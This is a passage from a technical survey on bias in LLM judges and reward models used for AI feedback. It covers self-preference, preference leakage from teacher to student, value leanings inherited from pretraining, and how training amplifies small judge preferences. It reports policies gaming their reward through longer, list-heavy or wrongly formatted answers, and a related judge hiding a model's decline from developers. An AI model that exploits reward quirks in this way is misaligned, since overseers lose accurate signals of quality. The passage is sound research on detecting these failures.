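In all of these tests, the judge could only infer authorship from the text. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested the effect of stating authorship in the prompt. To avoid differences in writing style, they had models choose text instead of writing it. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 ready-made sentences. The same ten models then rated the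 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but most other judges also rated its selections highly. The researchers then adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. This reduced the average self-preference to 0.003 points. Leaving out judges after seeing their scores can be a way to get a desired result, and with all ten included the average was 0.18 points. A more flexible analysis of all ten also found no significant average effect, but it found large differences between judges, much as Yang and colleagues did.

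The researchers then paired selections that a judge had rated about equally, and told the judge that each was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of the labels were false. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "other" label, with an overall difference of 0.43 points. The true author made no significant difference. Compared with their ratings without labels, six judges raised their scores for "own" and lowered them for "other", while GPT-5.5 only lowered them for "other".

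The effect was smaller when the judges rated research proposals on a ten-point scale. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by about 0.2 points but lowered its feasibility score by about 0.1.

Chae and colleagues see their results as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because each model had recognisable habits of selection and still didn't favour its own choices. The test is weak evidence for this, since the models all selected from the same ready-made sentences and none could have found its own wording more predictable. The study does show that a label alone can change a judge's verdict.

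Most AI feedback prompts don't name the author, and giving every answer to a prompt the same author label does little harm because it shifts all their scores together. The risk is greater when the model has to compare its own draft with someone else's, or judge whether its revision has improved on an outside answer.

### Machine-written and human-written text

If judges favour predictable text, they may also prefer language models' writing in general to people's. The research group Epoch AI found a preference of this kind when it tested current models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the programme's tasks, which include graphic design and planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later round with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none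 met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

In the formula, $A$ is zero when the human work is always better, so every vote a model gives itself is unearned credit. But even a judge that chose at random would vote for itself half the time, and a model that can't yet produce work of that standard may also fail to recognize what makes it good. Separating these causes would require a swap like Roytburg and colleagues', replacing the judge's own work with equally flawed work from another model. If the judge preferred that work to the human work just as often, the cause would be a preference for machine-written work or an inability to judge, not self-preference.

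Labels for an answer's source can bias judges in the opposite direction. Chae and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Marioriyad and colleagues, *The Silent Judge*, in which judges favoured answers attributed to an expert most, then those attributed to a human, then those attributed to a language model. A judge can therefore favour text labelled as human while preferring machine-written text when there is no label.

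In RLAIF, both answers usually come from a model, so a judge's general preference for machine-written text cancels out. The preference matters when a judge filters a collection that mixes human and model answers, because the judge would then reject human answers more often than it should, shifting the data towards machine-written text.

### Preference leakage

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. The student picks up some of the teacher's habits, so a judge that favours its own writing may also favour its students' writing. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*.

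1. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts.
2. The researchers trained three copies of a small pretrained model, one on each teacher's answers.
3. The three students answered the questions of two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.
4. Each teacher acted as judge and compared the students' answers in pairs.

Let $W(i,j)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of teacher $i$, in a contest with the student of teacher $j$. The preference leakage score is

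$$\text{PLS}(i,j)=\frac12\left[\frac{W(i,i)-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}+\frac{W(j,j)-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right]$$

where $\bar W_i$ is the average of the two judges' win rates for student $i$, and $\bar W_j$ the same for student $j$. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student 60% of wins against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student only 45%. The average is 52.5%, so GPT-4o is 14.3% above it. Gemini gives its own student 55% and GPT-4o gives that student 40%, so Gemini is 15.8% above the average of 47.5%. The score is about 15%. When the students are evenly matched, the score roughly equals the gap between the two judges' win rates in percentage points.

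With Mistral-7B as the student, the average score over both benchmarks was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. With the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the scores were 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%.

The score measures how much two judges disagree, but it can't be used to tell which of them is biased. If there are no ties, one student's wins are the other's losses, so both halves of the formula contain the same gap. The large scores all involve Gemini, so Gemini might have favoured its own student while the other two judges were neutral, or GPT-4o and Llama might share a preference that Gemini lacks. The two near-zero scores don't prove that the judges are fair either, since two judges with the same bias would also score near zero.

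Leakage fell as the relationship between the judge and the teacher became more distant. Li and colleagues measured this with students built on Mistral-7B:

| Relation between judge and teacher | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Related model from the same series | 8.9% |
| Related model from a different series | 2.8% |

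The second row means that a developer can use a teacher with a different name from the judge and still get almost the full effect. Leakage also grew with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared.

The judges identified their own students' answers with an accuracy of only 30% to 53%, no better than guessing. A small trained classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of their teachers. This suggests that the judges prefer these answers because they are familiar, rather than because they recognise whose they are. In a later run, rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting cut it to 9.8%. Changing only the wording reduced it less.

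The result most relevant to AI feedback comes from a version in which the teachers supplied only preference labels. The student first learned from human-written examples, then wrote pairs of answers. A teacher chose between them, and the researchers used those choices to train the student with DPO. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell to 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when the student learned from the teachers' own text. Labels can only select among answers that the student already writes, so they probably carry less of the teacher's style. The exact size of the 5.2% score is uncertain because it comes from one pair of students, and the two benchmarks gave 7.7% and 2.7%.

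A model in training can also be its own judge, as in DeepSeek-V4. Self-preference in the narrow sense of favoring its own answers over other models' has no effect there, because the same model wrote every answer it compares. A preference for predictable text could still matter, since some of the model's answers are more typical of it than others. Rewarding the typical answers would make its writing more uniform, even if people liked the unusual ones just as much.

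### How a related judge can hide drift

Developers often use the same model, or a close relative, to supply training data and to judge the result. Suppose people prefer the newly trained version of a student model to the old one in only 45% of comparisons, but training has also made its answers more like the judge's. If people's preference for the new version is $h$ in log-odds (here about −0.2), and the resemblance adds $k$ to the judge's, the judge prefers the new version with probability $\sigma(h+k)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The judge will therefore prefer the new version in most comparisons if $k$ is greater than about 0.2.

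Li and colleagues' scores give a rough estimate of $k$. If GPT-4o and Gemini were equally biased, a score of 23.6% would mean that each gave its own student about 62% of wins in an even contest, so $k$ is about 0.5. The judge would then prefer the new version 57% of the time, and the developer would mistake a decline for progress. With the 5.2% from DPO, $k$ is only about 0.1, and the judge would prefer the new version 48% of the time, understating the decline but still detecting it. On these figures, a related judge can easily hide a fairly large drift in a student trained on its text, but only a small one in a student trained on its labels.

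The developer wouldn't detect this bias from the judge's high agreement with human raters on benchmarks such as MT-Bench. The bias grows only as the student model comes to resemble the judge, and most models in those benchmarks are unrelated to the judge.

Li and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements with human choices in two ways. First, they compared rankings on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is the judge, with those on a leaderboard of human votes. Three Vicuna models, which they treat as students of GPT-4, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, and GPT-4 itself ranked one place higher. Differences this small, in four models, could easily come from the different questions on the two leaderboards. Second, they used human-labelled pairs in which one answer came from such a student. GPT-4 chose the answer humans had rejected 17.8 percentage points more often when that answer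 was the student's than when it was the other one. This is direct evidence that GPT-4 departs from human preferences in favour of its students, but the measure compares error rates as Wataoka and colleagues' does, so it also depends on how often the students won.

A judge from another company is a partial safeguard, and a panel of judges helps only to the extent that its members' preferences differ. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 come from different companies, but they hardly disagreed about each other's student models. If they shared a bias, the developer would have needed human raters to detect it, because replacing one judge with the other wouldn't have exposed it.

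## Value preferences the judge brings from its own training

Two answers can be equally accurate, clear and long but differ in what they treat as important. If a user asks whether to take a better job in another city, one answer might stress the user's career and another the friends they would leave behind. In RLHF, the preference labels are supposed to determine which kind of answer the model learns to give. But reward models and judges both start as pretrained language models, and either may favour one kind of answer because of the text it was pretrained on.

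### Scoring every one-word answer

The clearest evidence comes from reward models, because researchers can examine their scores exhaustively. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, did this with ten leading open reward models. Their method, exhaustive token search, relies on the fact that a language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens (words and pieces of words):

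1. The researchers choose a question that invites a one-word answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"
2. They pair the question with every token in the vocabulary and record the reward model's score for each. There are about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma.
3. They sort the tokens by score.

Of two reward models from the same developer, the one built on Gemma ranked variations of "love" highest, and the one built on Llama ranked "freedom" highest. Both ranked some words for minority groups near the bottom, next to slurs or broken computer code. Christian and colleagues suspect that the words for minority groups appear mostly in rejected answers in the preference data, in which case this fault comes from that data and not from pretraining.

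The human rankings for comparison came from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two items from Wikipedia and choose which they rank higher. About 12,500 visitors had made 1.8 million choices among roughly 7,500 items. The reward models scored the same items as answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept.

The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.29 between a reward model and the visitors, and 0.55 between two reward models. Ignoring ties, a reward model therefore agreed with the visitors on the order of about 64% of pairs, and with another reward model on about 78%. Visitors ranked "Universe" first, but the models ranked it 320th on average. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th, and the models ranked it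 about 6,600th.

The figure of 0.29 is a poor measure of how far the models' values are from people's, because the visitors weren't a representative sample, saw pictures, and were asked "Which do you rank higher?" rather than about greatness. The study also doesn't show why the reward models differed from each other. The base model predicted which rankings were similar, but its effect was weak once the researchers accounted for each model's place on the RewardBench leaderboard. Three of the four Gemma-based models were in the top five and all six Llama-based ones were between 10th and 20th, so the effects of base model and leaderboard place are hard to separate.

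### Agency and communion

A follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), tested the base model's influence directly. It used ten leading reward models, 54 versions of the question, and a psychologists' dictionary of 263 words for two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals ("success", "skills", "capability") and communion covers relationships ("love", "friends"). Half the versions asked for the greatest or best thing and half for the worst.

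When the question was positive, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The 2025 study had found that reward models tend to score common words higher whatever the question, but this tendency can't explain the reversal, because familiarity with agency words would have raised their scores in both cases.

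The averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). With bell-shaped distributions, a random draw from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The preference for agency is also only relative, because even Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

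A second dictionary, of moral words, gave less consistent results. For positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But only the difference in care clearly reversed for negative questions. The differences in authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect familiarity more than values.

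### Tracing the difference to the base models

Christian and colleagues then examined the language models before any reward training. Llama 3.2 3B gave relatively high probabilities to agency words as answers to positive questions, and Gemma 2 2B did the same for communion words. The difference appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions, so it already existed after pretraining.

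They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, RLHF aims at a policy

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\beta\, r(x,y)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to question $x$, and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Solving for $r$ gives, up to a constant and a scale, $\log \pi_r - \log \pi_{\text{base}}$. Any model can therefore count as another model after training on some reward, and the log ratio of their probabilities reveals what that reward would be.

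The raw ratio is largest for junk tokens that neither model would write, so the researchers weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

$$\tfrac12(p+q)(\log q-\log p)$$

Suppose Gemma gives a word a probability of $p=0.1$ and Llama gives it $q=0.4$. The raw log ratio is 1.39 and the weighted score is 0.35. If Gemma gives a junk token a probability of one in a billion and Llama gives it one in a million, the raw ratio is 6.9, but the weighted score is almost zero.

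Under the reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B, the token "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion). The gap generally widened with model size, though these comparisons used only the "greatest thing ever" question.

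### How much preference data it takes

A reward model's values depend partly on its base model, even when the training labels are the same. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with identical data and settings. With the 77,000 preference pairs in the Skywork collection, the gap between the two models' values narrowed early, then stopped closing about a third of the way through training.

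In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, it took about 100,000 to reduce the difference, more than developers typically used for RLHF in 2022. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's, and their gap with both other families remained after 100,000 pairs. A published pair of Gemma- and Llama-based reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may preserve its preferences too.

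The controlled runs are good evidence that some of a reward model's preferences don't come from its labels. They don't show how much this matters for ordinary answers, which are much longer than one word and differ in many other ways. The models were also small, at 2 and 3 billion parameters, and larger ones might need more or less data.

The study also compared the models only with each other, so the gap between Gemma and Llama could be an error in either one, depending on which is closer to people's preferences. Even if two reward models agreed, few people might share their preference. A prompted judge, which isn't a reward model, may have the same leaning, since the instruction-tuned models did, but giving "freedom" a high probability as an answer is different from choosing an essay that praises it.

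### How judges weigh the same qualities

In longer answers, a judge's values can appear as the weights it puts on different qualities. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, first overall and then on 87 separate attributes such as clarity, empathy and level of detail. They then fitted, for each judge,

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(b+\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d})$$

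where $\mathbf{d}$ records which answer has more of each attribute, $\mathbf{w}$ holds the judge's weights, and $b$ is a constant.

When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For one pair of home workout plans, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which was better, yet all 19 rated the same plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight rated the other plan more insightful. The judges' attribute weights still differed when Cao and colleagues fitted them to identical attribute judgments, and each judge's weights were stable when refitted on different halves of the data.

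The 85.9% figure somewhat overstates how often judges agree, because it excludes two judges with severe position bias and any comparison where either judge changed its verdict with the order of the answers. Agreement was also much lower on some of the most important attributes, such as factual accuracy (64.2%). Still, different priorities clearly account for part of the disagreement. The base model's family can't fully explain those priorities, since Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy above correctness, while Gemma 4 31B weighted following instructions above correctness.

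### Judges and people on moral questions

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) is the best direct comparison of people and models on moral questions. It used 500 short scenarios of five types: everyday wrongdoing, duties and excuses, justice, overall welfare, and character. Three people from a pool of five labelled each scenario, as did seven models. For three of the five types, people and models also chose their reasons from a fixed list.

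Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of items. Two people agreed with each other on 88.1% of items, but a majority is easier to match than a single person, and a fourth person would match it on between 88% and 93%. The models are therefore at the lower end of that range.

The paper's kappas, about 0.85 for these models and 0.755 for the people, make the models look better than the agreement rates do. Those rates imply that the human kappa was calculated using a chance agreement of 0.51 and the models' kappa using only about 0.22. With 0.51 for both, the models' kappa would be about 0.77.

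People and models differed more in their reasons than in their verdicts. In one scenario, someone who should pay at a toll booth says, "No because I stole this car." The three people and all the models rejected this excuse, but two of the people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong. Across the scenarios about duties, the most common reason was "irrelevant" among people (37.9%) and "morally wrong" among the three frontier models (57.0%). The models also cited promise-keeping much less than people did.

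People's reasons also vary. On duties, the moral principles selected by two people overlapped by an average of 0.265 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.235 for a person and a model. The frontier models overlapped with one another far more, at 0.478, and leaned the same way, which is better evidence that models differ from people. Preference labels would not reveal these differences until a case came up in which keeping a promise and avoiding harm favored different answers.

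### Cultural and political questions

In *The Culture Within* (2026), people and two language model judges decided whether answers fitted a documented cultural norm. Each judge matched about 86% of the 105 human labels, with kappas of 0.72 and 0.73, but both tended to be stricter than people. The judges accepted about 49% of the answers, while people accepted 59%. One judge was stricter in 13 of its 15 disagreements with people, and the other in 12 of 14.

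Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested whether judges share a standard that people don't. Five judges and three people scored 1,182 answers about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. If judges and people were measuring the same quality with some noise, the correlation between a judge and a person would be about $\sqrt{r_{JJ}\,r_{PP}}$, where $r_{JJ}$ is the correlation between two judges and $r_{PP}$ is the correlation between two people. Dividing the actual correlation by this number gives a rough measure of how far the two groups share a standard, where 1 means they share it completely.

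| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person | Shared standard (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.58 |
| Invented content | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.67 |
| Meeting the task's requirements | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.83 |

Judges and people came closest on the third criterion, which is the easiest to check. On the other two, the judges agreed with each other about as well as people did, but they were partly measuring something different from what people measured. Mukherjee and colleagues call those two criteria subjective, but neither is really about values. A weaker command of Malayalam or Odia could produce the same pattern. The study is good evidence that judges can agree with one another for reasons people don't share, but weaker evidence that those reasons are cultural.

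There is little direct evidence on judges' political preferences. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three model judges and three people placed 100 answers on a left-to-right scale, and their average scores correlated at 0.626. But a correlation can't show whether the judges tended to place answers further left or right than the people did.

*PoliticsBench* (2026) had three judges score one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one balanced response on a scale where positive numbers mean left-leaning. The average scores were 50.1 for the left-leaning response, −62.3 for the right-leaning one and 15.5 for the balanced one. The judges may place the political centre too far to the right, so that neutral text looks left-leaning to them, or the balanced response may have leaned left. No human raters scored the balanced response. The scores also measure a text's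 political position, so they don't show that the judges would prefer answers from either side.

### Judges and models' descriptions of themselves

Judges and the models they rate might also have the same idea of what a good assistant is like, since developers train both to be one. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) offers some evidence of this. Each of the 25 models answered 300 questions about its own behaviour 30 times, and the answers grouped into five traits. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) then rated 2,500 of the models' replies to ordinary prompts on the same traits, and 151 people rated 300 of those replies. No judge rated models from its own company.

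Models' descriptions of their own responsiveness, meaning how well they adapt to the user and engage with the request, correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The correlation with the judges' ratings remained after controlling for length and formatting. We would expect this if judges and models shared an idea of a good assistant that people don't see reflected in the replies.

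But it holds only for responsiveness, one of the five traits. On the other four, self-descriptions correlated with the judges' ratings at between −0.11 and 0.20, and on verbosity they were closer to people's ratings than to the judges'. The difference on responsiveness has a p-value of 0.042. If the five traits were independent, at least one would show a difference this large by chance about one time in five. Contreras calls the finding suggestive, which seems right.

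In the study, judges' ratings of how wordy a model is correlated at 0.87 with its average word count, while people's ratings correlated at 0.44. Part of this gap is due to noise, because each model's human score rests on a median of only 37 ratings. The reliability of those scores was 0.31, and correcting for it raises the human correlation to about 0.79 ($0.44/\sqrt{0.31}$). Judges probably rely on word count more than people do, but the difference is much smaller than the raw gap. These ratings also measure how wordy a model seems, which is different from whether raters prefer its text.

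Across the five traits, the models' self-descriptions barely predicted how people rated their behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.09. This limits what researchers can learn from asking models about their values. *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2025) compared the priorities that 75 models and 376 people set for a well-functioning AI. Most models ranked the priorities in the same order as people did, though some exaggerated the differences between them. However, a model that states the same priorities as people may still apply different ones when it judges.

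### Whose judgment counts as human

Each of these comparisons depends on who the human raters were. Machidon and colleagues' five annotators shared a broadly Central European background, and annotators from elsewhere might have seen more or fewer broken promises. The seven people in Cao and colleagues' small human study agreed on 92.8% of attribute comparisons but only 57.6% of overall choices, though most of the cases were picked because judges had disagreed on them. Like the judges, these people saw the same qualities but ranked them differently. Reporting only the majority vote as the "human" answer hides such differences.

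*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open models with each demographic group separately. The human data were ratings by 971 people of how polite, intimate or offensive a text was, on a five-point scale. For each group, the study measured how closely the distribution of ratings matched the probabilities that a model gave to the five points. The similarity score is 1 minus a quarter of the average distance, in scale points, that probability would have to move to make the two distributions identical.

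The models agreed most closely with White, college-educated raters, and equally closely with men and women. Pretrained models scored 0.089 higher for White raters than for Black raters, equivalent to moving about a third of the probability by one point. The gap was 0.047 for instruction-tuned models, which is consistent with the bias originating in pretraining. Telling a judge to answer as a member of a particular group didn't reliably help, and when the group was a minority, it tended to move the judge's answers further from that group's.

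Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, reached a different answer with seven older reward models and American opinion surveys. Those models came closest to people from the South with less formal education. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because holding an opinion on public policy is different from rating someone's email. The measure may also explain part of the difference, since a reward model that scores all the options about equally will look closest to whichever group is most divided, even if the model has no leaning. Both studies suggest that claims about a judge's agreement with "humans" on such questions should specify which humans.

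More varied raters can't fully solve the problem if the answers they see are too alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that people's preferences vary far more than the answers of many leading models. If both answers to the question about moving for a job put the career first, neither a human rater nor a judge can express a preference for putting friends first.

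## How training on a judge's labels changes the model

A model trained on a judge's verdicts can greatly amplify the judge's slight preferences. Suppose a judge compares two versions of an answer with the same content, one written as a list and one as prose, and picks the list 60% of the time. A model that wrote lists for half its answers before training on these verdicts can end up writing them for nearly all.

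### How a small preference grows

During reinforcement learning, the policy earns a reward for its answers and pays a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a single question, training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$, $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability, $r(y)$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. (In the previous section $\beta$ multiplied the reward, so a larger value meant a weaker penalty. Here a smaller value does.)

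At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't bring any gain. This requires $r(y)-\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ to be the same for every answer, which gives

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. DPO aims at the same optimum.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge that picks the list with probability $q = 0.6$ implies a reward gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.405$ between list and prose. The odds of a list therefore change as follows:

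$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before}\times\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A policy that writes lists 50% of the time starts with odds of 1. If the judge prefers lists 60% of the time, training with $\beta = 1$ raises the odds to 1.5, so the policy also writes lists 60% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds rise to $1.5^{10}$, about 58, and the policy writes lists 98% of the time. If the labels had come from people who picked lists 45% of the time, training with $\beta = 0.1$ would have cut the share of lists to 12%.

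| Lists chosen in the labels | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 40% | 12% | 2% |
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.9% |

A model trained on a judge's labels could write lists 98% of the time, instead of 12% with people's labels, even if the judge agreed with people on 85 of every 100 pairs in which one response is a list. This could happen if the judge chose the list in the 45 pairs where people chose it and in 15 others.

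The experiments below use values of $\beta$ from 0.002 to 0.12, so 0.1 isn't extreme. But these values are hard to compare between studies, because the scale of the reward also matters. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by that constant. GRPO rescales rewards within each group of answers, so if the answers in a group differ only in layout, a reward gap of 0.01 changes the policy as much as a gap of 1.

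The calculation assumes that the reward model learns the gap exactly and that training continues until the policy reaches the optimum, though developers usually stop earlier. It also assumes that lists and prose have the same range of quality, so neither format gains an advantage from better content.

The least realistic assumption is probably that the judge has the same mild preference on every question. A judge could also favour lists 60% of the time by always picking the list on 60% of questions and always picking prose on the rest. A policy trained on that judge's verdicts would learn for which questions the judge prefers a list, and its share of lists would level off at about 60%. Real judges fall somewhere between these cases, so the table is better read as a guide to the direction and possible size of the effect than as a forecast.

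The formula doesn't depend on who made the labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people also favour lists in ordinary preference data, so human labels can push a policy to an extreme too. Training on a judge's labels adds the risk that the policy moves towards something people don't want, or moves further than human labels would have taken it. Random errors, such as those from answer position, only shrink the gap.

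### Longer answers

Much of the older evidence on length comes from human labels. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained Llama-7B models on three datasets with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm). The answers became longer every time:

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Average length before | Average length after | Share of reward gain not due to length |
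|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | 2% |
| Stack | Votes on a technical forum | 203 tokens | 257 tokens | 53% |
| RLCD | Synthetic | 59 tokens | 94 tokens | 27% |

The synthetic labels were assigned without a judge. A model wrote one answer when told to be helpful and another when told to be unhelpful, and the dataset marks the first as preferred.

The researchers calculated the last column by sorting answers into groups of similar length and measuring how much the reward rose within each group. The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because the trained model's answers were so much longer that few could be matched with answers of similar length from before training. A run with a stronger penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, gave 15%. In both runs, most of the gain on WebGPT came from longer answers. Length probably mattered less for Stack because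 its answers were already near the length limit.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. Simulated raters preferred the resulting models to the starting models 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets. With the learned reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%.

These raters were language models and may have favoured longer answers, but that bias can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. Training for length must have changed something else the raters liked, perhaps the amount of detail.

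*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found similar growth in the length of Reddit post summaries, again with human labels. The summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected, yet training doubled the length of the model's summaries and of the passages it copied from the post. When the researchers instead rewarded consistency with the source, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, so they contained less that could be wrong.

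Current judges can have the same effect when they supply the reward. *RLAR* (2026) reports that models trained with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge wrote answers 30% longer than models whose reward came partly from fixed rules. GPT-5 is a much newer judge, so this result confirms that the problem didn't disappear with the models of 2023. But the comparison is between a judge and rules, not a judge and people, who might also have rewarded some of the extra length.

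### Lists, bold text and other formatting

Training can make a model write more lists even when the labels show no preference for them. In the human preference data for helpful dialogue that Eisenstein and colleagues used, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists with three of the five reward models, and also when the researchers averaged all five models' scores.

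If the policy also started at 8%, this change multiplied the odds of a list by about 11.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of 0.24 would be enough to produce it, which is equivalent to choosing lists 56% of the time. The reward models must have acquired this preference indirectly. Lists may resemble other things people chose, such as answers that cover more points, or the preference may come from pretraining.

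Using several reward models didn't help because they all had the same preference. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when reward models share a bias, training a policy on their average reward leads it to the optimum for that biased average.

A very small amount of data is also enough to give a reward model a strong preference for lists. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started with UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by GPT-4. They removed the answers that contained lists, then added a small number of pairs that each showed the same answer with and without a list, with the list version labeled as preferred. These labels were artificial and did not come from people or a judge.

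| Share of added list pairs | How often the reward model preferred the list |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% |

The filtered UltraFeedback data contained at most 71,600 pairs, so about 100 added pairs were enough to raise the preference for lists from 51% to 71.5%. Such pairs are unusually effective because the two answers differ only in the list, while answers in ordinary preference data also differ in other ways. The experiment also removed every natural example that might have taught the reward model when a list is a bad idea.

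Zhang and colleagues then trained policies with these reward models. Llama-3-8B already used many lists and much bold text, and it used more of both after DPO, even with the reward model trained without added pairs. Both features increased more with the reward model trained on added list and bold pairs.

They also compared DPO on a fixed set of answers with training in which the policy kept writing new answers for the reward model to score. Formatting increased more with new answers, both under PPO and under repeated rounds of DPO. A single round of DPO on 20,000 pairs had about the same effect as fixed-set training on 60,000, so the amount of data didn't cause the difference.

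The exponential formula offers one possible explanation for the effect of repeated DPO rounds. Zhang and colleagues updated the reference model after each round, so the penalty applied only to the distance from the latest model. Each round therefore multiplies the odds of a list again. With a 60% preference and $\beta=1$, the share of lists would rise from 50% to 60% after one round and to 77% after three. PPO didn't restart the penalty in this way, but its policy could still learn to repeat whatever its reward model overrated.

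In the same study, GPT-4 favoured emojis and links, but human raters didn't. Those features would test AI feedback better than lists, because human labels and a judge's labels should change a model's use of them in different directions.

*RLAR* reports a more recent case of models following a formatting habit instead of the instructions. Models trained with three conventional reward models scored zero on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The instructions required a particular marker before the final answer, but the models used the boxed format required by another set of maths problems. They scored zero because of the format, not because they had lost mathematical ability, but any user or program that needed the specified format would have got a useless answer every time.

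### Training against a judge with a known bias

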